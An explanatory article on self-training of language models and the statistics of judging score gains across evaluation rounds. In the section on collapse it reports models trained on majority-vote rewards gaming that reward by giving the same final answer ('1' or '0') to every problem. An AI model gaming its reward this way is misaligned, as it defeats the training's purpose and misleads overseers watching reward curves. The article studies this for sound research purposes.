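# Do Rising Scores Across Evaluation Rounds Show That a Language Model Is Learning From Its Own Outputs?

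## What the claim says and what it would take to establish it

Self-training means updating a language model on text that it produced. Usually, a developer gives the model a batch of problems, collects its answers, discards some, trains the model further on the rest, measures the result on a test, and repeats the cycle. Suppose the test has 500 mathematics questions, and the model gets 60% of them right before any self-training, 64% after one cycle and 67% after two. Each of these measurements is one evaluation round. The scores may well have risen because the model is learning from its own outputs, but luck, a more lenient grader or leaked test questions could have produced the same increase.

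Researchers have built loops like this. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026) describes a single cycle in which Qwen3-30B-Instruct, a model with downloadable weights, was trained on its own solutions to programming problems, with no check on whether they worked. Its score on LiveCodeBench v6, a coding test, rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) describes a repeated cycle in which an automatic check runs each generated program and rejects the failures, and gains accumulate across rounds. The evidence for such methods used to be a single comparison of accuracy before and after training. According to *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), researchers now widely accept that this is not enough.

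### The terms

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen body of text. Each step shifts the weights slightly to make that text more probable. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. The loop above has three checkpoints, one per score. Some loops give each output a number, called a reward, and adjust the weights to make high-reward outputs more likely.

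A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The rule usually compares the model's answer with a gold label, a reference answer that comes from outside the model. A test is held out if the developer has kept its questions out of training, which can be difficult. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote all 164 test problems by hand for Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. They did this because Codex had trained on a large share of the code on GitHub, where more than ten public repositories already held solutions to problems from one popular programming contest site.

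Models normally pick their words partly at random, so the same checkpoint can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Evaluators therefore distinguish a test item, which is one question, from a trial, which is one attempt at it. The solve rate is the share of trials on one question that the model gets right. It estimates pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

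Say a model attempts a question four times and succeeds once. Its solve rate is 1/4, so the estimate of pass@1 is 0.25. For pass@2, look at the ways of choosing two attempts out of the four. There are six such pairs, and three of them include the successful attempt, which gives 0.5. Chen and colleagues' general formula does the same counting for n attempts of which c are correct:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

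C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, so the fraction is the share of selections with no correct attempt. Chen and colleagues show that putting the solve rate p directly into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a biased estimate in general. In the example, it gives 0.44 instead of 0.5.

Pass@1 and pass@k can differ widely. Codex solved 28.8% of the test problems with one attempt each, and a version with extra fine-tuning solved 37.7%. With 100 attempts per problem, and credit for any success, Codex solved 70.2%. Three sample problems from the test had single-attempt success chances of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Even at 0.005, a model would succeed at least once in 100 attempts about 39% of the time. An average accuracy such as 64% combines questions with high and low chances of success, and it can rise because the model more reliably solves questions it already solved sometimes.

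### Three statements in one

The claim that rising scores show a language model is learning from its own outputs has three parts: that the model's true accuracy on the test rose, that the content of its own outputs caused the rise, and that the improvement carries over to questions outside the test.

True accuracy here means the average of pass@1 over the test's questions, with the prompt, settings and grader held fixed. A single evaluation round only estimates this value, which the average score would approach over many repeated rounds. Content means what the outputs say about the problems, including their reasoning and answers, not their length, layout or the fact that some training took place.

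Accuracy can rise after a model trains on its own outputs even if the content of those outputs didn't cause the rise. For example, a model may often solve a problem but fail to put its answer where the grading program reads it. Fine-tuning on its own properly formatted answers fixes this. The improvement is real under that test's rules and would recur if the test were repeated, but properly formatted wrong answers might have produced it equally well. The Qwen3-30B-Instruct result raises the same question about content. No filter removed the faulty programs, so the gain cannot have come from telling the model which of its programs worked. Something else about the sampled text, or the settings used to sample it, must explain the gain.

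The content can also cause a rise that is limited to the test questions. A method called TTRL rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, using the majority answer in place of a gold label. Xu and colleagues point out that users normally run it on the unlabelled test questions. A higher score on those questions may be genuine and may come from the model's own outputs, but it doesn't establish whether accuracy on other questions has changed. For their main comparisons, Xu and colleagues drew training problems from a separate stream and checked that it shared no questions with the tests.

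The claimant should state how broadly the improvement is supposed to apply. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models, or two checkpoints of one model, can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy also carry uncertainty about which questions happened to be included in the benchmark. Even generalized accuracy covers only similar questions. The claim that a model has become better at mathematical reasoning is broader, and it requires construct validity, meaning that the score must be good evidence of the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters*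 (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, found weaknesses in construct validity in almost all of them.

Campbell and Stanley (1963) distinguished internal from external validity in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, a handbook for research on teaching. They called an experiment internally valid if the treatment caused the difference observed in that experiment. External validity concerns the other people, settings and measurements to which the effect extends. They considered internal validity the minimum, without which an experiment cannot be interpreted.

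Establishing the three statements one at a time is not quite enough to support the combined claim. Suppose a team trains one copy of a model on its own outputs and a second copy on text with no useful content. The first copy rises from 60% to 67% on a test, while the second stays at 60%. This is good evidence that the outputs caused the rise on that test. The team then gives a fresh exam to the starting model and the 67% checkpoint, and the checkpoint scores higher. This does not show that the model's own outputs made it better at new questions, because the second copy never took the fresh exam and might have gained just as much on it. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) states the general principle that good grounds for each of two inferences are not enough to justify joining them. The system, the population of questions, the conditions, the outcome and the period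 all have to match between the two inferences, or somebody has to show separately that the mismatch is harmless. In this example, the team can easily fix the problem by giving both exams to both copies.

### A path from outputs to later answers

The probability that a language model gives a particular answer depends on its weights, the text it is given (its context) and the settings for generating text. If all three are the same in the third evaluation round as in the first, so are the probabilities, and nothing the model wrote in between has had any effect. The first step is therefore to check whether the weights, context or settings changed, because this can rule out the claim without any statistics. A model with fixed weights and no stored memory cannot learn between rounds, so if its scores rise, something else caused the rise.

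A model can learn from its own outputs only if they can affect what it produces later. They can do this through the weights, if training on them changes the model, or through context, if a person or program saves them and includes them in future prompts as notes, worked examples or a memory file.

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), separates model optimization, which changes the weights, from inference refinement, which improves an answer as the model produces it without changing the weights. A model that drafts, criticises and rewrites an answer may well score higher than one that answers straight away, but unless something stores the result, the model is unchanged when it gets the next question. Turning refinement on could therefore raise scores once between rounds, but it could not by itself make them rise steadily.

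If the model runs on the developer's own machines, the check only requires comparing files. Checking a commercial service takes more care, because the provider may change how it serves the model, and an application may carry memories from one session to the next. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises outside evaluators to record the model version, the provider and every relevant setting alongside the full logs.

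Finding a path from the model's outputs back into the model shows only that learning was possible. The path may also carry information from other sources. Yang and colleagues require a "self-improvement" loop to run without continuous human supervision, but they allow it to use outside teachers, verifiers and reward models. If a filter keeps only the answers that match gold labels, information from the labels enters the weights along with the model's text. Training also may not do what its designers intended. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a one-line error in TRL, a widely used training library, that made the computed weight updates wrong. The training curves still looked healthy, and the models appeared to improve.

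### The rival explanations

The loop follows what Campbell and Stanley called the one-group pretest-posttest design, in which researchers measure a group, treat it, and measure it again, with no untreated group for comparison. They included it as a "bad example". Adding a third score helps only to a limited extent, because the model is trained in every interval and there is still no period without training for comparison.

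They listed the factors other than the treatment that could change the second score. One of these, maturation, does not apply here, because stored weights do not change just with the passage of time, as pupils do when they grow older, hungrier or more bored between tests. The other factors have counterparts in language model evaluation, some closer than others.

Training may help for reasons unrelated to the content of the outputs, as with the misplaced answers. This is closest to what Campbell and Stanley call "history", meaning other events that happen between the two measurements. They give the example of a 1940 study in which students' attitudes changed after they read Nazi propaganda. France fell during the study, which seemed a more likely cause of the change.

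Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data, resembles the threat to validity known as testing. People taking an intelligence test for the second time gain three to five IQ points on average, even if nobody has told them what they got wrong. A model with fixed weights gains nothing from taking a test, so the earlier exposure has to come through training data or stored memory.

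A change in the prompt, settings, questions or grader can raise the score of an unchanged model. This is called evaluation drift, and it corresponds to instrumentation. For essays graded by people, Campbell and Stanley suggested mixing the early and late ones and grading them without knowing which came first. The same method works for a model's saved answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also wants the scoring criteria and graders to stay the same across versions and dates. It is less strict about prompts, since the best prompt for one model may work badly for another. But when the claim is that a model learned between rounds, a new prompt is a second treatment that could also explain a higher score.

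Chance alone can also make scores differ, because each round samples the model's answers afresh. Campbell and Stanley's list covers chance mainly under regression to the mean. In their invented example, a class averages 10 on two tests that correlate at 0.5, and nobody learns anything in between. The pupils who scored 7 on the first test average 8.5 on the second. Similarly, if an evaluator re-asks only the questions a model failed in the first round, its score on them will rise even if it has learned nothing.

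Finally, a developer may have tried many checkpoints, runs or tests and reported the best. The highest score is usually high partly through luck, so it tends to overstate the model's true accuracy, a bias known as the winner's curse. Campbell and Stanley used the term "selection" for a slightly different problem, in which the groups already differed before the treatment. A related difference arises here if the developer picked either the reported run or its baseline for its score and simply measured the other.

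## How training on its own outputs can raise a model's accuracy

In the simplest training loop, a model is fine-tuned on all of its own outputs and has almost nothing to learn from them. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60% of its attempts, and a developer fine-tunes it on 1,000 attempts, about 600 of them right. The training text gives the right answer about as often as the model already did. The gradient, which is the direction in which a training step pushes the weights, averages exactly zero over a model's own unselected samples. One batch may contain 620 right answers and the next 580, so the weights still move, but in no consistent direction.

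Useful self-training therefore needs something that favours some outputs over others. Sampling settings can do this without any check on correctness. If the developer bars improbable words during sampling, the text contains fewer of them than the model would normally write, and training on that text makes the model use them less even without the restriction. This is a plausible reason Qwen3-30B-Instruct improved after training on its own unfiltered programs. Most self-training loops, though, favour outputs that appear better, and they differ in who or what judges them.

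### Keeping the answers that match a gold label

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced one of the best-known loops in *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner. It starts from questions with known answers but no worked solutions. The developer gives the model a few worked examples, and the model writes out its reasoning and an answer to every question. The developer keeps the attempts that reach the known answer. On each question it missed, the model tries again with the correct answer as a hint. If its reasoning now leads to that answer, the developer deletes the hint and keeps the reasoning, as though the model had solved the question unaided. The developer then fine-tunes the model on everything kept. The improved model goes through the questions again and solves more of them, which provides more training text for the next cycle.

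Part of what the model learns here comes from outside it. If the solve rate is 25%, one solution in four is right before filtering, and all the remaining solutions reach the right answer afterward. Filtering relies on the gold labels to select these solutions, but the model produced the reasoning in them. The hints add even more outside information because they contain the whole answer.

Zelikman and colleagues ran a comparison that helps separate the contribution of the answer key from that of the self-written reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, a test with five options per question, the language model GPT-J reached 72.5% with STaR and 60.0% when they fine-tuned it to give the gold answers directly, with no reasoning. Both versions used the same answer key, so the key alone can't explain the difference, and the self-written reasoning added something. But the filter never checked that reasoning,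 and a random guess is right one time in five, so some bad reasoning gets through.

In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, the same kind of outside information comes from running the programs instead of from an answer key.

### Rewarding agreement with the majority

TTRL (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and a closely related method, Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), train a model without an answer key. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes the SRT loop. The program draws 16 problems and has the model write 32 solutions to each. The most common final answer to a problem becomes its label. Every solution that ends in that answer gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0. One training step makes the rewarded solutions more likely. The updated model then writes the solutions for the next batch, and those solutions determine that batch's labels.

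This can work well for a while. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on three problem sets and tested it on three separate sets of competition problems. At its peak, SRT roughly doubled the starting model's average accuracy. With two of the three training sets, its peak matched that of ordinary reinforcement learning with gold labels.

The training signal includes no gold labels. People still choose the problems, picking ones with short final answers that a program can compare. Beyond that, information about which answers are right has to come from the model's own distribution of answers, which may contain more of it than a single attempt does.

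### The model as its own judge

Voting doesn't help much with a request such as a letter of complaint, because no two answers will be identical. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had the model grade its responses instead. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on human-written answers and on examples of grading. Another fine-tuned model had produced these examples, and they kept only the ones whose scores agreed with human rankings of the same answers. In each cycle, the Llama model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored them out of five against a written rubric. Training made the highest-scoring response more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely. The updated model then wrote and scored the responses in the next cycle.

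A GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 9.9% of the time for the first version, 15.4% for the second and 20.4% for the third. These figures measure preference, not accuracy. The average answer more than doubled in length between the first version and the third, and automatic judges tend to favour long answers. Outside information enters the loop through the human answers and rankings, the rubric, and the prompts written by a separate, fixed model. After that, the loop relies on the model's ability to pick out answers that are better than its typical one.

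### Checking, generating and sharpening

Song, Zhang and colleagues formalised that last condition in *Mind the Gap* (2025) as the generation-verification gap. In the version that Shafayat and colleagues use, generation accuracy is the chance that a single attempt is right, and verification accuracy is the chance that the answer selected from n attempts is right. The selection may use a vote, a self-assigned grade or some other rule. The gap is positive when verification accuracy is higher than generation accuracy. If selecting is no more accurate than answering once, the model gains nothing by imitating the selected answers.

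In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of what happens when there is such a gap, a process they call sharpening. The developer picks a score that the model can compute for its own responses, such as the probability it assigns to the whole response. Sharpening moves the model's probability onto the response with the highest score. The model doesn't already produce that response every time because it writes one word after another, and finding the most probable complete response would mean searching an astronomical number of them. Scoring an existing response takes little computation. Sampling many responses and picking the best does some of the search but takes a lot of computation for every question. Training on the picks stores the result in the weights.

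The method can amplify a good response only if the model generates it first. If the highest-scoring response has a probability of 1 in a million, a developer who takes 64 samples will almost certainly miss it. Huang and colleagues show that the number of samples the simple select-and-imitate method needs depends on the average of one over this probability. Reinforcement learning that explores during training can do better in some cases. The theory doesn't guarantee that the highest-scoring response is correct.

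Majority voting shows both possibilities. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in 60% of its attempts and gives the same wrong answer in the rest. On a second question, it is right in only 40% of its attempts and again gives a single wrong answer in the rest. The table gives the chance that the majority answer is right.

| Number of votes | Solve rate 60% | Solve rate 40%, one rival answer |
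|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The second column holds only if all the wrong votes go to one answer. If the 60% were spread evenly over six wrong answers, each would get about 10 of the 101 votes and the right answer about 40. The right answer would then almost always win, even though the model is wrong more often than right.

Training makes the model more likely to give the answer that won the vote. If six of ten attempts at the first question are right, the average reward is 0.6. The usual training methods reward each attempt relative to the average, so the six right attempts get +0.4 each, the four wrong ones get −0.6, and the solve rate rises. On the second question, the six attempts with the wrong answer get +0.4 and the four correct ones get −0.6. A gold label would have reversed the signs, giving the correct attempts +0.6 and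 the wrong ones −0.4. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, continued training on the majority reward drives the probability of the model's likeliest answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

The effect on a test score depends on the mix of questions. If three quarters of the questions are like the first and one quarter are like the second, average accuracy rises from 55% to 75%. If the split is even, accuracy stays at 50%, although the model now answers each question the same way every time.

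On this account, accuracy after training can't exceed the accuracy of the original model's majority vote, because the model ends up giving the answer that won the vote on each question. In TTRL, accuracy did exceed that limit. Before training, the majority of 64 attempts by Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 66.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test of 500 problems. After training, the model's single attempts were more accurate than that on average, and the majority was right on 85.2%. Training on some questions must somehow have improved the model's answers to others.

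### Why wrong votes can still teach the right lesson

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue against analyzing training one question at a time. Each training step adds up the gradients from a whole batch of questions, 256 in their runs, and applies the total to weights that all the questions share. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, in all three models they checked. A wrong label therefore has very little effect on the question it belongs to.

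In the first batch for the main model, Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. The researchers calculated that a small step along the combined majority-vote update would still make the correct answer more likely on 82% of these, because the rest of the batch outweighed the wrong label.

So what matters is how the errors from many wrong labels add up. Wilson and colleagues compare the total update under majority-vote rewards, G_mv, with the total that gold labels would have given on the same responses, G_gold. The two can differ only through questions whose majority is wrong. They split the majority-vote update into two parts:

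G_mv = (1 − β) G_gold + E⊥

Here β is shrinkage, the fraction of the gold update that is lost, and E⊥ is misdirection, the part of the update at right angles to the gold one. Shrinkage acts much like taking a smaller step in the right direction, and only misdirection changes the direction. For example, if random grading mistakes flip 30% of the right-or-wrong marks, the expected update is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4 times the gold update, which makes it shorter but leaves its direction the same.

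Misdirection fades in a large batch if the errors are incoherent, meaning that they share no common direction across questions. Picture each question's gradient as an arrow. A hundred arrows of length 1 in unrelated directions mostly cancel, and their sum has a length of about 10. If the arrows share even a slight common direction, that part grows in proportion to their number and eventually dominates. For a batch of B questions, a share ε of which have a wrong majority, the size of the misdirection relative to the gold update is R, where

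R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

The s terms are the typical lengths of the error arrows and the gold arrows. The ρ terms are the average alignment between two arrows of the same kind, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means identical ones.

Suppose 40% of the majorities are wrong, both kinds of arrow have the same length, the gold alignment ρ_g is 0.02, and there is no shrinkage. If the errors are incoherent (ρ_e = 0), a batch of 16 questions gives an update about 29 degrees off the gold direction. With 256 questions the update is 14 degrees off, and with 2,560 it is 5 degrees off. If the errors are instead as well aligned as the gold gradients, with the error rate still at 40%, the update stays at least 22 degrees off however large the batch is.

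The actual errors were incoherent. On Qwen3-4B-Base before training, the average alignment between gold gradients was 0.022 on questions where the majority answer was correct and 0.0066 on questions where it was wrong. The average alignment between majority-vote errors was 0.0004 and 0.0002 respectively, about what a purely random reward gives.

Wilson and colleagues then compared the updates directly on five models from the Qwen and Llama families. They used the cosine of the angle between two updates, which is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. Even two gold updates don't reach 1 if they come from different questions. Depending on the model, their cosine was between 0.37 and 0.84. A majority-vote update agreed with a gold update about equally well: 0.600 against 0.606 on Qwen3-4B-Base, for example, and 0.399 against 0.438 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the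 widest gap. After a correction for the noise from using a limited set of questions, the estimated cosine was between 0.997 and 1.013 on every model, and 1 lay inside every 95% interval. (Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.)

A further test held the error rate fixed and changed only the pattern of the errors. Flipping 20% of the gold marks at random left the corrected cosine at 1 within error. Flipping the same share by a rule, marking down the longest correct responses and marking up the shortest incorrect ones, lowered it to 0.29. Flipping 31% by this rule made it slightly negative, so the update pointed away from the gold direction. This is strong evidence that a shared pattern in the errors causes the damage. It also indicates that majority voting should fail on misconceptions that affect many questions in the same way.

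The result explains how training on one question can help a model answer another. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66. This 20% rate is nearly three times what repeated sampling alone produces. A later section discusses whether such cases count as solving new problems.

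The two kinds of training had different results even though their directions at each step were nearly identical. After 20 steps, the accuracy of the majority answer from 64 attempts on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with gold labels. Single-attempt accuracy rose by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with gold labels. Training with votes therefore produced about nine tenths of the gold-label gain on single attempts but only about a quarter of the gain in majority accuracy, roughly as sharpening would predict. Doubling the batch did not close the gap, so misdirection within single steps is probably not the cause. Small errors may instead accumulate from step to step. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues checked, the errors built up slightly faster than unrelated ones would.

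All the training runs used Qwen3-4B-Base, and Qwen models can improve even under rewards unrelated to correctness. The gradient measurements cover more models, but they describe single steps, and what happens in long runs makes it doubtful how far the measurements apply to them.

### Collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SRT on DAPO, a set of 17,398 problems, mostly from competitions. Accuracy on the separate tests at first rose about as fast as it did with gold labels. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while training with gold labels kept improving the model. By step 1,200, the SRT-trained model responded to every problem with incoherent text and the final answer 1.

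If every attempt at every problem ends in 1, every attempt agrees with the majority and earns the full reward. Developers call this reward hacking, which means that the model gets a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. The rewards jumped at about the time the accuracy fell, so a developer who watched only the training curve would have thought the model had suddenly improved.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority-vote rewards. By step 846, the model had settled on 0 as its answer. When asked how to prepare a sugar solution of a given concentration, it correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a problem about a spinning wheel after deriving the right formula.

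The model could evidently still solve the problem. *Co-rewarding* (2025) supports this on a larger scale. Models that had collapsed under majority-vote training on mathematics did about as well on coding and general knowledge tests as they had before the collapse. Models that collapsed when rewarded for their own confidence got worse on those tests too. The likely reason is that majority-vote collapse mainly affects what the model writes in the answer box and leaves most of its reasoning intact. A test score can therefore drop sharply when the model has lost little ability, and better formatting can raise a score when the model has gained little.

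A model that gives the same answer to every question is also making about the most coherent error possible, since every question pushes it the same way. The incoherence that Wilson and colleagues measured must therefore disappear before a model reaches that point. Their analysis stops at step 20, after 5,120 questions. The SRT run on DAPO used smaller batches and had gone through some 6,400 to 9,600 questions at its peak. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but the reassuring cosines may well describe only the early part of a run, before training goes wrong. There was already an early hint of trouble in the majority-vote run, where the gap between reward and true accuracy had widened from 0.09 to 0.15, while it barely changed in the run with gold labels.

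Several changes delay or prevent the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse within three passes through the easiest third of DAPO, or when they trained on the 30 problems of a single competition. In the second case, the model soon settled on one answer per problem. Once the votes are unanimous, every attempt earns the same reward, so the reward no longer changes the weights. Stopping at the peak also works, but finding the peak required a small set of problems with gold labels, which reintroduces some of the outside information the method was meant to avoid.

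They also tried taking all the majority-vote labels from a frozen copy of the starting model, which made training stable and gave comparable accuracy. Wilson and colleagues report a less favourable result for frozen labels, which at step 20 delivered only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for labels from the current model. Both findings can be true, because an update that is too short mostly slows learning, and the frozen copy's labels stay the same even if the model being trained answers 1 more and more often.

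The starting model matters at least as much as the training method. In Rahman and colleagues' main experiments, only the mathematics-specialised Qwen models improved under majority-vote rewards. Llama-3.2-3B failed to improve at first, but succeeded when they trained it further on mathematical text and worked reasoning before starting the loop. This fits the sharpening account, in which majority voting can only bring out abilities the model gained in earlier training.

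### Learning through stored notes

A model's outputs can also affect its later answers without any change to its weights, if the model keeps notes and reads them. *AstronautBench* (Yu and Tian, 2026) tested this with the video game Outer Wilds, in which the player explores a small solar system for about 22 minutes until its sun explodes, and then everything resets except what the player has learned. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol with fixed weights. As it played, it wrote notes on what it had found and linked each note to the recorded frames that supported it. After each of eight rounds of play, it answered 164 questions about the game world and had to cite the moments in its play where it had learned the answers.

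Correct answers rose from 24 (14.6% of the questions) to 44 (26.8%). Two language models acted as judges and checked whether the cited evidence supported each correct answer. According to one judge, it supported 18 of the 24 in the first round and 26 of the 44 (59%) in the final round. According to the other, it supported 19 and then 30 (68%). The agent thus gained 20 correct answers but only 8 or 11 supported ones, depending on the judge.

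The unsupported answers have several possible explanations. GPT-6.1 Sol may have known facts about Outer Wilds from its original training, since the game came out in 2019 and has a detailed wiki. The agent also attempted more questions over time, from 27 in the first round to 48 in the last, and a greater willingness to answer could by itself raise the number of correct answers. The judges may have underrated some of the evidence, because they did not know what every character and object in the game looks like. Even a supported answer doesn't prove learning, because the model might have already known the fact and found a frame that fit it.

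Yu and Tian ran each condition only once. Their agent with the notes reached 57 places in the game, and their agent without the notes reached 47. But the difference cannot be attributed to the notes alone, because the agent without them never answered the questions and, unlike the other agent, was not told that a quiz was coming.

Giving two agents the same instructions, attempts and computing time, but removing one agent's memory, would settle the matter. The number of attempts has to match because retries alone can raise scores. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) cites results from MemGUI-Bench, a test of agents that operate graphical interfaces, in which allowing retries raised one agent's score by 14.9 points. Another agent scored 20.0 points lower without long-term memory, even with the same three attempts.

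## Random variation between evaluation rounds

A model that has learned nothing between two evaluation rounds will usually still score differently in each. One reason is that it picks its words partly at random. If the questions change between rounds, the new set may also happen to be easier. Training adds variation too, because the order of the examples, and often the outputs the model generates to train on, depend on a number called the random seed, so a different seed produces different weights. Rounding differences in the hardware can change an answer even when the developer has switched off random word choice.

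### The standard error of a score

If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. About 95% of the time, the two are within 1.96 standard errors of each other. For a model that gets 60% of 200 questions right, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points, so its long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 67%. With 36 questions the standard error would be 8.2 points, and with 500 it would be 2.2. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, Verma (2026) recalls a ranking from a 36-example test that changed when the test grew to 500 examples.

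Suppose the model scores 66% after a cycle of self-training. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives two ways to judge the gain. One treats the scores as unrelated measurements and combines their standard errors:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Here that comes to 4.8 points. Dividing the 6-point gain by 4.8 gives a z-score of about 1.25. If the two rounds had used separate sets of questions, an unchanged model would show a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 21% of the time. This probability is the p-value, which researchers conventionally want to be below 5%.

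The other method, a paired test, relies on both rounds having the same questions. The model got 120 right in the first round and 132 in the second. Suppose it got 20 questions right that it had missed before, missed 8 that it had gotten right, and had the same result both times on the other 172. If the model hadn't changed, each of those 28 switches would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance that 28 tosses split at least as unevenly as 20 to 8 is 0.036, so the same 6-point gain passes the conventional threshold under this test.

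Pairing helps because two checkpoints of one model mostly find the same questions easy. The unpaired calculation allows for the possibility that the second round had easier questions, which cannot have happened if the questions were identical. In Miller's notation, x₁ and x₂ are the two checkpoints' expected scores on each question, and the variance (the square of the standard error) falls by twice their covariance:

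Var(paired) = Var(unpaired) − 2 Cov(x₁, x₂) / n

The paired result depends on both the net gain and the number of questions that switched. If the model had gained 40 questions and lost 28, its score would also have risen from 60% to 66%, but the p-value would be about 0.18. Readers cannot tell these cases apart if the developer publishes only the two percentages.

### Several answers to each question

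Sampling one answer per question is an unreliable way to measure what the model has learned. If an unchanged model has a 50% solve rate on a question, its result will differ between two rounds half the time. On a 200-question test with solve rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%, about 67 results would change, and about 33 of those would go from wrong to right and look newly learned. The paired test remains valid because chance gains and losses balance on average, but this many chance changes can hide a real improvement.

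Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from sampling different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Sampling more answers per question reduces only prediction noise. Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons of language models, so more answers are often worth the extra computation. In one example, Wang compared two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software repair tasks. Averaging each task's result over five consecutive checkpoints raised the z-score for the difference between the runs from 1.7 to 3.5.

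The table applies Miller's formula for planning a test to two rounds of 200 questions. It assumes that solve rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and correlate at 0.9 between the rounds.

| Answers per question in each round | Smallest true gain that a paired test detects 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12 points |
| 4 | 6 points |
| 16 | 4 points |
| 64 | 3 points |

With one answer per question, the test would detect a true gain of 6 points only about 30% of the time. Beyond 64 answers there is little left to gain except by adding questions. Miller estimates that detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes about 1,000 questions, even with no prediction noise. (That figure rests on an arithmetic slip. For the correlation of 0.5 that Miller assumes, the formula gives about 730.)

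Wang also points out a weakness of the usual training curve, which plots scores on the same questions at each evaluation. Because the questions don't change, the curve's fluctuations come from prediction noise and training but not from data noise. A smooth curve can therefore make a gain look more certain than it is if the claim is about similar questions in general, not just the ones in the test.

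The simple formula also fails when questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage, and Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error of a model's score. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that even the standard correction gives standard errors that are too small when there are few groups, and evaluators often draw their questions from only 2 to 10 sources. If another language model grades the answers, the choice of grader adds uncertainty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that ordinary standard errors were 53–70% smaller than ones that allowed for the choice of grader and the wording of its prompt.

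### Small tests and reported gains

Many claims of progress in mathematical reasoning have relied on AIME'24, the 30 questions of a 2024 American school competition, where one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) ran nine models on this test and two others, 20 times each, changing only the seed that controls answer sampling. It reports a standard deviation between runs, a measure of their typical spread, of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because independent answers to 30 questions cannot produce a standard deviation above √(0.25 / 30), or 9.1 points, and the paper's main results list none above 8.9 for AIME'24. Even with a standard deviation of 5 points, two single runs of an unchanged model would differ by 7 points or more about a third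 of the time.

They also ran the same models on five computing clusters, and AIME'24 scores varied by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. Hardware may not explain all of this variation. If each score averaged ten runs, as most of their AIME scores did, random sampling alone would typically produce a gap of about 4 points between the highest and lowest of the five scores.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under uniform conditions, with ten runs on the smallest tests and three on the others. Many of these models were trained with reinforcement learning, the reward-based kind of self-training. Most of those built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, showed no significant improvement over it. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10–15% on several tests, but in the retest their three models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME'24,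 against 28.7% for the starting model.

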